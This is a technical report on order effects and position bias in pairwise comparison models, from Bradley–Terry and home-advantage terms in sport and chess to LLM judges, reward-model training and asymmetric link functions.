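# Order effects and asymmetric choice links in pairwise judgments by people and AI models

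## Pairwise choices, the Bradley–Terry model and the symmetry it assumes

Pairwise comparison is a method of measurement in which a judge looks at two items at a time and says which is better. Psychologists, statisticians and sports analysts have used it for about a century, and developers of AI systems now use it to rank and train chatbots. The usual tool for turning the answers into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a score and predicts each choice from the difference between two scores. In its ordinary form, the model assumes that display order does not affect the choice, but it often does, for both people and AI models. An order effect is any change in the probability of a choice caused by display order alone. It is usually called position bias when the judge is a rater or an AI model.

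### Two answers on a screen

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between answers from different language models, as a running example. In a typical case, two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so it is worth checking a recent source. Suppose a rater sees these as answers A and B, respectively, and picks B. That choice is one record, with no score for either answer and no measure of how much better B is.

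Researchers use pairwise choices, even though each one carries little information, because they are easy to collect. People find it easier to compare two things than to rank a long list, as Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. A comparison can also separate two items that a person would put in the same "like" category. But the data have no zero point, so two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

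The best-known collection of such choices about chatbots comes from Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models shown side by side. Arena computes its rankings from the votes with the Bradley–Terry model. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard and that the company's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

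Human votes are slow and expensive. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey above, puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and reports that many teams new to this work use feedback from AI models instead. An LLM judge is a large language model used to decide which of two responses is better. Lambert reprints the judge prompt for MT-Bench, an early test of chat ability. The prompt contains the user's question, two answers labeled A and B, and instructions to give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. It also includes an instruction to avoid position biases and not to let the order of the answers influence the decision. By 2026 LLM judging had become a standard way to evaluate language models, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *OSCAR*, and developers often pool the verdicts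 of several judges.

### From choices to scores

Write s for an item's score, the number that stands for its quality or strength, and x for the gap, the score of one item minus the score of the other. The Bradley–Terry model gives the first of the two a probability of winning equal to

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of −1 gives 0.27. An equivalent form uses positive strengths π = e^s, so that item i beats item j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j).

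The odds of winning are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and in this model the gap x is the natural logarithm of those odds. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 (the number e) to 1. Gaps add along a chain of items, so odds multiply. If i is one unit above j and j is one unit above k, the odds that i beats k are about 7.4 to 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations of the model, including one from this multiplication rule alone. It traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

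The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change any prediction, so an analyst has to set the overall level by convention, usually by making the scores sum to zero or setting one reference item's score to zero. For the same reason, scores from two separate studies are comparable only if the studies share at least one item.

The curve σ is one of many possible link functions. A link function is any function F that turns a gap into a probability of winning, and each common one corresponds to some distribution of noise in the judge's impressions. The main alternative to σ is the normal distribution curve, which gives the Thurstone model. Cattelan fits this model to the choices of 303 students in Vienna, who said which of two universities they would prefer for a semester abroad. London scores 0.982 and Paris 0.561, and the normal curve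 turns that gap of 0.421 into a probability of 0.66 for London. In the raw data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Counting each of those 26 as half a win for each university gives London 199 out of 303, also 0.66. The Bradley–Terry curve needs a gap of about two thirds to give the same probability. The two models put scores on different scales, but their predictions are usually very close, so either is suitable for most purposes.

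### What the fit matches

To find the scores, an analyst normally uses maximum likelihood: of all possible sets of scores, take the one under which the observed choices were most probable. For the Bradley–Terry model this has a simple consequence. Let m_ij be the number of times items i and j met, and w_i the total number of comparisons that item i won. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to s_i to zero gives

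w_i = Σ_j m_ij σ(s_i − s_j).

The left side is the number of wins for item i. The right side is its expected number of wins under the fitted scores, given the opponents it met. Maximum likelihood makes the two equal for every item. Hamilton and colleagues call this the "retrodictive criterion", and *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses the term "balance condition". This report uses "win-matching property".

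A fitted Bradley–Terry model matches each item's total wins, but not necessarily its wins against each opponent. In one example, three items are compared in pairs, 100 times per pair. Item 1 beats item 2 in 70 comparisons and item 3 in 91, and item 2 beats item 3 in 70, so the win totals are 161, 100 and 39. The fitted scores are very close to 1, 0 and −1, which reproduce these totals to the nearest win. But the prediction for each pair is off by about three wins. The model predicts 73 wins for item 1 over item 2, when there were actually 70, and 88 over item 3, when there were actually 91.

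The totals are also all that the fit uses. Given how often each pair met, two datasets with the same win totals produce the same scores, however the wins fell among opponents. Statisticians express this by saying that the win totals are a sufficient statistic. (The scores are finite only if no group of items wins every comparison against the rest. An item that never loses would need an infinite score, because any finite score leaves its expected wins short of its actual ones.)

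Hamilton and colleagues point out that win-matching can produce biased scores because the number of observations is finite. They are replying to an argument for win-matching, which they quote, that results alone cannot show that a team should have won more often than it did. A more important problem for what follows is that if something other than quality helped an item win, matching its total wins includes that help in its score.

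### Swap symmetry

The formula above does not include display order. Suppose the first-shown item, on the left of the screen, wins with probability F(score of first − score of second), where F is the link function. Let x be the score of item i minus the score of item j.

When i comes first, it wins with probability F(x). When j comes first, j wins with probability F(−x), so i wins with probability 1 − F(−x). Swap symmetry is the property that an item's chance of beating another is the same in both display orders. It requires F(x) = 1 − F(−x), or

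F(x) + F(−x) = 1

for every gap x. At x = 0 the condition forces F(0) = 1/2, so two equally good items must split the choices evenly. The logistic curve satisfies the condition, as 0.73 + 0.27 = 1 illustrates, and so does the normal curve. A link that violates it at any gap is an asymmetric link.

Theorists usually write the condition into their definitions. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, count a link as valid only if it never decreases and satisfies F(t) = 1 − F(−t). Their paper otherwise criticizes Bradley–Terry and its relatives for being too rigid. For example, if a buyer always takes the more economical car when the difference in fuel economy is large, and otherwise goes by comfort, no single score per car can reproduce the buyer's choices. They therefore drop the scores and require only that if i ranks above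 j, i beats any third item at least as often as j does. But this looser class still has one fixed probability for each pair, with the chance that i beats j and the chance that j beats i summing to 1, so it cannot represent an order effect even though it does without scores and link functions.

A symmetric fit is a Bradley–Terry fit with no term for display order. With n items, it has n − 1 free parameters, all of them differences between item scores. A win for item i over item j adds log σ(s_i − s_j) to the log-likelihood whichever item was shown first. Whatever the scores, the model therefore gives i the same probability of winning in "i then j" as in "j then i". Predicting different probabilities for the two orders requires another parameter, most simply a constant β added to the log-odds that the first-shown item wins. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) treats the symmetric fit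 as the special case in which that constant and the other bias terms are zero, and calls it the "naive model".

The assumption is easy to check for LLM judges, because many of them give a probability for each verdict. Under swap symmetry, the probability that i wins in one order and the probability that j wins in the reverse order sum to 1. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that they may not sum to 1 in practice, and its method makes the probabilities symmetric before fitting any Bradley–Terry model.

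### Chosen and rejected

The same formula sits inside the training of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, which gives a score r to any response, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each pair in the data, training lowers the loss

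−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where "chosen" is the response that the judge preferred. This is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of one choice with its sign reversed. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response is one unit ahead, 0.69 when the two are level and 1.31 when the chosen response is one unit behind, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the current scores get wrong.

Reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than a leaderboard, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Arena at the time had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 choices, far too few to estimate a separate score for each. The reward model therefore has to compute scores from the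 text, and win-matching holds for features of the text instead of for single items. In the simplest version, where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fit makes each feature's total over the winning responses equal to its expected total under the model.

This change preserves swap symmetry. The reward model scores each response separately and has no input for screen position, so swapping the two responses only flips the sign of the gap between their scores.

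Preference data often cannot support a model with a position term, because the files don't record display order. Anthropic describes its public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness as having a pair of texts per line, one "chosen" and one "rejected". Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, requires columns with those same two names and makes a third, for the prompt, optional. Neither format has a field for which response the judge saw first. Conversion to pairs can also discard the strength of a preference. Some early projects had raters express it on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a binary choice for training. Losing the strength rating makes the data coarser, but losing display order is worse in one respect, because an order effect can no longer be estimated from the file. Liu and colleagues, whose own records keep the displayed order,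 note that relabelling the preferred response as A would erase the information that a position term needs.

### A judge who prefers the first answer

A judge's log-odds of choosing the first-shown answer might equal the gap plus a constant β = 1. If two answers, P and Q, are equally good, the gap is 0 and the log-odds are 1, so this judge picks whichever answer comes first 73% of the time.

| Display order | First-shown answer wins | P wins | Q wins |
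|---|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Q, then P | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Each order half the time | 73% | 50% | 50% |

Swap symmetry fails here because F(0) + F(0) is 1.46, not 1. The first-slot preference D is the chance of choosing the first of two equally good items minus the chance of choosing the second, which here is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. In general, D = tanh(β/2), which runs from −1 for a judge who always chooses the second item to 1 for one who always chooses the first. Liu and colleagues describe a far more lopsided LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which saw the same pairs of responses in both orders and chose the first-shown response in more than 99% of its judgments.

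Suppose the judge in the table compares P and Q 200 times and an analyst fits a symmetric model to the results. If P always came first, it has about 146 wins; if the two orders alternated, it has about 100. The fit receives the win totals without the display orders and has to reproduce them with scores alone. What scores does it produce in each case, and does alternating the orders still correct for the order effect when one answer really is better than the other?

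## Models with a term for order or home advantage

The usual way to keep an order effect out of the scores is to add one parameter to the model. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver proposed multiplying the strength of the second-shown item by a constant that is the same for every pair. Multiplying the first-shown item's strength by the inverse of that constant gives the same probabilities and is easier to read. If the multiplier on the first item is e^β, item i, shown first, beats item j with probability

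e^β π_i / (e^β π_i + π_j).

The odds that i wins are then e^β π_i/π_j, and their logarithm is s_i − s_j + β. Multiplying a strength by e^β therefore adds β to the log-odds, and this β is the position term of the judge who picked the first of two equal answers 73% of the time. It shifts the logistic curve to the left by β, so the first-shown item has an even chance when it is worse than its rival by β. For positive β, F(x) + F(−x) is above 1 at every gap x.

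Statisticians had already dealt with order in the 1950s. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) lists Scheffé's 1952 analysis of variance, which allowed for order effects, and Harris's 1957 extension of Thurstone's model.

### Adding to a strength or multiplying it

Two years before the multiplicative model, Beaver and Gokhale had published an additive one. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* gives its formulas. When i comes first,

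P(i wins) = (π_i + δ_ij)/(π_i + π_j) and P(j wins) = (π_j − δ_ij)/(π_i + π_j).

The strengths sum to 1, and each pair has its own δ_ij, which is the same in both display orders. (The entry prints π_i in the second numerator. That must be a misprint, because the two probabilities have to sum to 1.)

In the additive model, coming first raises an item's chance of being chosen by δ_ij/(π_i + π_j), and coming second lowers it by the same amount. The average over the two orders is π_i/(π_i + π_j), so alternating the orders removes the effect, however unequal the items are. In the multiplicative model, alternating removes the effect only when the items are equally good.

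The additive formula can produce impossible probabilities. If two items have strengths of 0.30 and 0.02, the stronger one wins 94% of the time without an order effect. With δ = 0.03, its probability of winning from the first slot is 0.33/0.32, which is more than 1. δ_ij must therefore not exceed the smaller of the two strengths, and a single δ for all pairs must not exceed the strength of the weakest item in the study. The multiplicative model needs no such limit, because no value of β can raise a probability above 100%. With β = 1, the stronger item's chance rises from 94% to 98%.

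The size of δ also depends on the scale of the strengths, which sum to 1. Adding items to the study makes the strengths smaller, so δ has to shrink too. In the multiplicative form, the order effect does not depend on the strengths, which Mattos and Ramos (2021) consider an important advantage in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*. An analyst can state a prior belief about the order effect without first deciding how far apart the items are. Mattos and Ramos also point out that multiplication becomes addition on the log scale, which makes the term easy to combine with other extensions.

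Adding the order effect on the log scale also makes the whole model a logistic regression, so an analyst can fit it without a special program. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (Butler, 1997) describes the layout, in which each comparison is a row with 1 in the column of the first item, −1 in the column of the second and 0 elsewhere, and the intercept is the position term. *Paired Comparison, Triple Comparison, and Ranking Experiments as Generalized Linear Models* (Critchlow and Fligner, 1991) showed that the versions with ties and order effects also belong to the wider family of generalized linear models, which standard software could already fit.

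### One more total to match

The win-matching property survives the change. Each item's expected wins still equal its observed wins, with the expectations now computed from s_first − s_second + β. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β to zero adds one equation:

number of wins by first-shown items = Σ σ(s_first − s_second + β),

where the sum runs over all comparisons. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, put this in sporting terms: over the whole season, the expected number of home wins equals the observed number.

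Suppose a judge compares answers P and Q 100 times in each order. P wins 82 times when it comes first and 62 times when it comes second, so the log-odds that P wins are log(82/18) = 1.52 in the first case and log(62/38) = 0.49 in the second. The model sets these equal to x + β and x − β, where x is the gap between P and Q and β is the advantage of coming first. So x is half their sum, 1.00, and β is half their difference, 0.51. This judge would pick the first of two equal answers about 63% of the time. If P had always come first, the data would have determined only x + β, not x and β separately.

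The estimate of β is not always finite. If first-shown items win every comparison, any finite β makes their expected number of wins too low, for the same reason that an unbeaten item has no finite score. Butler and Whelan give an algorithm that detects such cases before fitting. It is more complicated than the check for the ordinary model, because knowing the sign of β can show which of two items is ahead, and vice versa.

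### Ties

Many judges can also call a tie, as the MT-Bench prompt allows. Davidson added ties to the Bradley–Terry model in 1970. The outcomes "i wins", "j wins" and "tie" have weights π_i, π_j and ν√(π_i π_j), and the probability of each is its weight divided by the sum of all three. Ties become more common as ν increases. There are none at ν = 0, and two equal items tie half the time at ν = 2. Ties are most likely between equal items, and among comparisons that don't end in a tie, the odds that i wins are still π_i/π_j.

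Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, credits the combination of ties and order effects to a 1988 book by H. A. David. With s_1 for the score of the first-shown item and s_2 for the score of the second, the three probabilities are

first wins: e^(s_1 + β/2) / T

second wins: e^(s_2 − β/2) / T

tie: ν e^((s_1 + s_2)/2) / T

where T is the sum of the three numerators. Half of β goes to the first item and the other half comes off the second, so the log-odds of a win against a loss are s_1 − s_2 + β, as before. Butler and Whelan trace the combination further back, to Davidson and Beaver's own 1977 paper. Butler's conversion formulas imply that the two versions are the same model, except that David's ν equals Davidson and Beaver's ν multiplied by e^(β/2).

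Let P be better than Q by 0.5, with β = 0.5 and ν = 2.

| Display order | P wins | Tie | Q wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Q, then P | 25% | 50% | 25% |

When Q comes first, its position advantage exactly offsets its lower quality, so the two answers win equally often and ties are most frequent. Butler proves that, in general, the tie probability peaks where the first-shown item is worse by β, not where the items are equal. A judge who keeps calling a pair a tie in one display order may therefore still prefer one of the two.

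With a tie counted as half a point, maximum likelihood now matches each item's total points, the first slot's total points and the number of ties. Butler concludes that in a full round robin, where every item meets every other equally often, ranking by points gives the same order as ranking by fitted scores, provided each item also has a proper balance of first and second places. This holds even with ties and an order effect, but it doesn't extend to the distances between scores.

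A simpler method is to count each tie as half a win and half a loss and fit the model without ν. Butler and Whelan note that this breaks the model's assumption of two possible outcomes, but can work well when the analyst wants the strengths and not the probabilities.

Some raters also say how strongly they prefer an item. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, models such answers by dividing the range of differences a judge might perceive between two items into categories, from a strong preference for one item through no preference to a strong preference for the other. The boundaries between the categories are called cutpoints. With three categories and the logistic curve, this approach gives a tie model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, in which judges call a tie when the difference is too small for them to notice. Without an order effect, the cutpoints lie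 symmetrically around zero. To allow for an order effect, Agresti suggests shifting all the cutpoints by the same amount, which is equivalent to adding β to the gap. He offers this as an extension and does not estimate the shift for his data on typewriter ribbons and soft drinks.

### Playing at home

In sport, the home team takes the place of the first-shown item, and the same β represents home advantage. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the manual for the R package BradleyTerry2, works through a standard example from a textbook by Agresti, in which seven baseball teams played each other at home and away. Baltimore, the weakest team, has a score of 0, and the other teams' scores are measured relative to Baltimore's.

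| Team | Score without home term | Score with home term |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Detroit | 1.44 | 1.48 |
| Toronto | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| New York | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Boston | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Cleveland | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The home term of 0.3023 multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35, so the home side wins 57.5% of games between equal teams. This can change which team is the favourite. Milwaukee has a 61% chance of beating Detroit at home and a 46% chance away, whereas the symmetric fit gives 54% at both venues.

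The evidence for a home advantage is fairly good, but the estimate of its size is rough. Adding the home term lowers the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 44.1 to 38.6, an improvement that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The estimate has a standard error of 0.13, so the data are compatible with a home win rate between equal teams from 51% to 64%. The teams rank the same in both fits. With the home term, their scores are 2 to 3% further from Baltimore's, so leaving it out made those gaps slightly too small.

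A single β assumes that every team gains equally from playing at home. Butler and Whelan drop this assumption by treating "Milwaukee at home" and "Milwaukee away" as two separate competitors. The log-odds for a game are then the home score of one team minus the away score of the other, and the fit matches each team's home wins and away wins separately. For seven teams, this takes 13 free parameters instead of 7. Butler, who attributes the idea to Davidson and Beaver, adds that there are rarely enough data to show that such a model is needed. In a comparison study, the same method would give each answer one score for the first slot and another for the second, and it would also need a lot of data.

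### The same term under other names

Published order parameters use different sign conventions and scales, so comparing them directly can give the wrong direction for an effect or a size that is wrong by a factor of two. The conversions below assume the logistic curve.

| Source | Order parameter | Value of β |
|---|---|---|
| Butler and Whelan | multiplier on the first item's strength | log of the multiplier |
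| Davidson and Beaver (1977) | multiplier on the second item's strength | minus the log of the multiplier |
| Butler | constant h added to the first item's score | h |
| Mattos and Ramos | constant added to the second item's score | minus the constant |
| BradleyTerry2 | coefficient of "at home" (1 for home, 0 for away) | the coefficient |
| Glickman | α, of which a quarter goes to each side | α/2 |
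| Agresti | δ, the shift from one order to the other | −δ/2 |

The size of the coefficient also depends on how the data are coded. BradleyTerry2 subtracts the away team's value of "at home" from the home team's, so coding away as −1 instead of 0 would make the difference 2 and halve the coefficient to 0.151, without changing the predictions. A position term from a Thurstone model is on the scale of the normal curve, and multiplying it by about 1.6 to 1.8 converts it to the logistic scale.

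### White's advantage in chess

In chess, the player with the white pieces moves first and has an advantage. Glickman suspected that stronger players might exploit this advantage better and also draw more often. He first checked this in 19,453 games between chess masters rated no more than 200 points apart. At a given rating difference, draws were clearly more common between higher-rated players. In the 11,802 games with a winner, White's advantage rose at most slightly with rating, a result Glickman calls less conclusive.

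His model extends David's. If m is the average score of the two players, he replaces the constant α with α_0 + α_1 m, and lets the tendency to draw depend on m in a similar way. Because his parameter is halved in the log-odds, White's position term is

β = (α_0 + α_1 m)/2.

He fitted it to 24,888 games from the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. These tournaments suit the question because players of very different strengths meet in the early rounds and players of similar strength meet later. Each player plays only about eight games per tournament, too few to estimate their strength well, so in one set of fits he started from the players' existing ratings. A score of 0 corresponds to a rating of 1500, and one unit of score to about 174 rating points. In a second set, he ignored the ratings and gave all players the same starting distribution.

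Glickman compared six model variants using the deviance information criterion (DIC), which combines misfit with a penalty for complexity. By the usual rule, a difference of more than two or three points counts as support for the model with the lower DIC.

| White's advantage | Draw tendency | DIC, ratings used | DIC, ratings ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| varies with strength | varies | 43,821 | 53,686 |
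| none | varies | 43,956 | 54,254 |
| constant | varies | 44,086 | 54,772 |
| varies with strength | constant | 44,553 | 54,593 |
| none | constant | 44,713 | 54,121 |
| constant (David's model) | constant | 44,658 | 54,927 |

The full model ranks first in both columns. In its better fit, α_0 is 0.363 (95% interval 0.289 to 0.434) and α_1 is 0.037 (0.000 to 0.074). For two evenly matched average players, β is 0.18 and White wins 54.5% of the games that have a winner. For two players with a score of 2 (a rating of about 1850), β is 0.22 and White wins 55.4%. Having White is worth about 32 rating points to the first pair and 38 to the second.

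Draws complicate the comparison. Under the fitted formulas, White wins 41.6% of all games between the average players, Black wins 34.7%, and 23.7% are drawn. For the stronger pair, White's share falls to 39.8% because draws rise to 28.3%, but White wins a larger share of the games that are not drawn. An analyst who looked only at the rate of first-slot wins would conclude that the order effect shrinks with strength, even though the fitted β grows.

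The DIC differences strongly favor a White advantage that grows with strength, but they are hard to accept. Among the variants that use ratings and let the draw tendency vary, the one with a constant White advantage scores 130 points worse than the one with no White advantage. The second is a special case of the first, so the extra parameter should worsen the DIC by only a point or so. The full model scores 265 points better than the one with a constant advantage, but the interval for the parameter it adds reaches down to 0.000, and such a parameter should improve the fit by only a few points. The most likely explanation is noise in the computation of DIC, which involves the strengths of more than 6,000 entrants. The intervals are a better guide. White's advantage is well established, and so is the rise in draws with strength (the parameter is 0.120, with an interval from 0.103 to 0.138).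 The rise in White's advantage with strength is small and only just distinguishable from zero.

### When the two slots carry different weights

An order effect that depends on the average score also arises in another way. Suppose a judge gives the two slots different weights, so that the log-odds of choosing the first item are w_1 s_first − w_2 s_second. With x for the gap and m for the average of the two scores, s_first is m + x/2 and s_second is m − x/2. Substituting these gives

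w_1 s_first − w_2 s_second = ((w_1 + w_2)/2) x + (w_1 − w_2) m.

The first term is the ordinary gap multiplied by the average weight. The second is a position term proportional to the pair's average score. Adding a constant b for a fixed preference between the slots and setting the average weight to 1 gives the log-odds of a win against a loss in Glickman's model, with b = α_0/2 and w_1 − w_2 = α_1/2. His chess estimates correspond to nearly equal weights, 1.009 on White's score and 0.991 on Black's.

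Larger differences between the weights produce a pattern that no constant β can represent. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for the first slot and 1.2 for the second, with b = 0. For two equally good items with scores of 2, the log-odds are 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8, and the judge picks the first 31% of the time. For two equally poor items with scores of −2, the log-odds are +0.8, and the judge picks the first 69% of the time. Psychologists have found this kind of reversal in people comparing successive sounds or images. If a study contains as many good pairs as poor ones, the two tendencies cancel, and fitting a model with a single position term gives an order effect near zero for a judge who has a strong one.

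For each pair judged in both orders, half the difference between the two log-odds, computed as for P and Q above, equals b + (w_1 − w_2)m, where m is the pair's average score. These values, when plotted against m, lie on a line that is flat if the position term is constant and slopes if the weights differ. The model is a restricted form of Butler and Whelan's model, which gives each item separate home and away scores. Here an item's first-slot score is b + w_1 s and its second-slot score is w_2 s, so the model has two extra parameters in total instead of one extra per item.

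Adding the same number c to every score changes no predictions in the ordinary model or in the model with a constant β. With unequal weights, it changes the log-odds by (w_1 − w_2)c, so b has to change by the opposite amount to keep the predictions the same. The value of b can therefore be interpreted only once the zero point of the scores is fixed, because b is the order effect for a pair whose average score is zero. In Glickman's fit, the zero is a rating of 1500 and α_0 is 0.363. If he had put the zero at a score of 2 on the present scale, α_0 would be 0.437 and the predictions would be the same.

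Most comparison studies have no counterpart to a chess rating, so analysts often make the scores sum to zero, which ties the zero point to the items in the study. Adding several strong items then moves the zero and changes b, even if the judge behaves the same way. Leaving b out while the scores sum to zero is worse, because it assumes that a pair of average quality has no order effect. If the zero point is free to move, leaving out b does not change the fit, because some choice of zero always makes b zero. Analysts cannot tell from the choices alone whether a judge has a fixed preference for one slot or has none and only places the zero of quality somewhere else.

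## Skewed noise and asymmetric links

Display order can enter a choice model through a position term or through the shape of the link function. Readers can easily mistake the source of an asymmetric link, because the best-known derivation of the Bradley–Terry model starts with skewed noise and ends with a symmetric link.

The derivation builds on Thurstone's 1927 idea that a judge forms an impression of each item, equal to the item's score plus a random error, and picks the item with the stronger impression. Economists call this a random utility model. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) apply it to people who compare chatbot responses, with errors from a Gumbel distribution. The probability that a Gumbel error is below z is exp(−e^(−z)). The distribution peaks at 0 and has a long right tail, so an error above 3 occurs in about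 5% of draws and an error below −3 in about two draws per billion.

Let ε_1 be the error on the first-shown item and ε_2 the error on the second. The first item wins if s_first + ε_1 is larger than s_second + ε_2, or equivalently if ε_2 < x + ε_1, where x is the gap. When ε_1 equals z, this has probability exp(−e^(−(x + z))). Averaging over the Gumbel distribution of ε_1, and writing u for e^(−z), gives

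F(x) = ∫ exp(−u(1 + e^(−x))) du = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

with the integral running from 0 to infinity. This is the logistic curve σ(x), which is symmetric even though the noise on each item is skewed.

### Why the skew cancels

The errors affect the choice only through their difference, so F(x) is the probability that ε_2 − ε_1 is below x. Suppose the two errors are independent draws from one distribution. Exchanging them changes nothing, so ε_2 − ε_1 has the same distribution as ε_1 − ε_2. Therefore

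F(−x) = P(ε_2 − ε_1 < −x) = P(ε_1 − ε_2 < −x) = P(ε_2 − ε_1 > x) = 1 − F(x),

provided exact ties have probability zero. This is swap symmetry, and the proof makes no use of the shape of the distribution. It doesn't strictly need independence either. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both items at once, and the link stays symmetric as long as exchanging the two errors leaves their joint distribution the same.

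Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh, who treated an impression as the result of many small stimuli. If the judge averages the stimuli, the impressions are roughly normal and the Thurstone model follows. If only the strongest stimulus counts, the impressions follow a Gumbel, Weibull or Fréchet distribution, and all three of these skewed distributions lead to the Bradley–Terry model. In the Weibull and Fréchet cases, quality multiplies the impression instead of adding to it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition without changing which impression is stronger, and the errors become Gumbel errors (mirror-reversed in the Weibull case).

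*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) reviews a family of links, due to Stern, that is based on a game. Two players score points at random times, each at a rate of e^s, and the first to reach k points wins. The time each player takes to reach k points follows a gamma distribution, which is also skewed. With k = 1 the link is logistic, and a player whose s is one unit higher wins 73% of games. With k = 2 the same player wins 82%. The curve gets steeper as k increases but stays symmetric.

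The direction of the skew matters when there are three or more options. The 2024 paper *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* covers choices among any number of options and compares errors from the largest extreme value (Gumbel) distribution with errors from its mirror image, the smallest extreme value distribution. If three items have scores of 1, 0 and 0, the best one is chosen 58% of the time with Gumbel errors and 62% of the time with the mirror image. With two items, both kinds of error give the logistic curve, so the direction of the skew can't be inferred from pairwise choices.

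### Unequal noise and the complementary log-log link

An asymmetric link requires the two slots to differ in some way, but a difference in the spread of their errors is not always enough. A judge might read the first answer closely and skim the second, so that the second impression is noisier. If both errors are normal with mean zero, their difference is also normal with mean zero, whatever their spreads, so the link is symmetric. Skimming flattens the curve but doesn't favour either slot.

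Gumbel errors of unequal size do break the symmetry. If the errors in the second slot are half the size of those in the first, the first of two equal items wins 55% of the time. An item better by 1 wins 83% of the time from the first slot and 73% from the second.

The extreme case has a Gumbel error on the first item and none on the second. The same formula results if the judge perceives both items exactly and makes a single Gumbel error in comparing them. The first item then wins if the error is larger than −x, which has probability

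F(x) = 1 − exp(−e^x).

This is the complementary log-log link. At a gap of zero it gives 1 − 1/e = 0.632, so the judge picks the first of two equal items 63% of the time.

The formula also describes a judge who chooses the second answer by default but switches to the first after noticing at least one reason to prefer it. If the number of reasons the judge notices follows a Poisson distribution with mean e^x, the chance of noticing none is exp(−e^x). Statisticians have used the curve since the 1920s to model whether a single outcome happens. Brathwaite and Walker (2016), in *Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice*, call it one of the oldest and best-known asymmetric choice models.

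Moving the curve sideways removes the preference between equal items. The shifted version is

F(x) = 1 − 2^(−e^x),

which is the complementary log-log link evaluated at x − 0.367. It gives exactly 0.5 at a gap of zero. This judge's error still has a long tail in favour of the first item, but its median is now zero.

### Splitting a link into quality and order

Write L(x) for the log-odds that the first-shown item wins when the gap is x. Any such function splits in exactly one way into an odd part, which changes sign when x does, and an even part, which stays the same:

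odd part: g(x) = (L(x) − L(−x))/2

even part: β(x) = (L(x) + L(−x))/2

The log-odds of choosing the first-shown item are g(x) + β(x), where g is odd and β is even. If β(x) is zero at every gap x, the link is symmetric, because σ(g(x)) + σ(−g(x)) = 1. Otherwise, β(x) adds the same amount to the first-shown item's log-odds whether that item is the better or the worse of the two, so for pairs with the same size of gap it works exactly like a position term. If β(x) is the same at every gap, it is the constant β of the ordinary model.

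An asymmetric link applied to the first item's score minus the second's is therefore an order effect, even if the model has no term labeled as one. For the complementary log-log link, the even part is 0.54 at a gap of 0, 0.92 at a gap of 1 and 2.73 at a gap of 2. A judge with this link favors the first slot at every gap, and more strongly when the items' scores are far apart.

The shifted link is harder to detect. F(1) is 0.848 and F(−1) is 0.225, or 1.72 and −1.24 in log-odds. Half the sum of these log-odds is 0.24, and half their difference is 1.48. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps. All the figures for this link are this report's own calculations from the formula, not measurements of a real judge.

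| Size of gap | Better item wins when first | Better item wins when second | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 68.1% | 65.7% | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 84.8% | 77.5% | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 99.4% | 91.0% | 3.72 | 1.40 |

Both items in an unequal pair do better with this judge when they come first, even though its first-slot preference D is zero. A test on equally good items would miss this bias. At a gap of 2, the worse item wins 9.0% of the time when it comes first and 0.6% of the time when it comes second. The difference comes from the long tail of the error, because the judge occasionally overrates the first item greatly relative to the second but almost never does the reverse.

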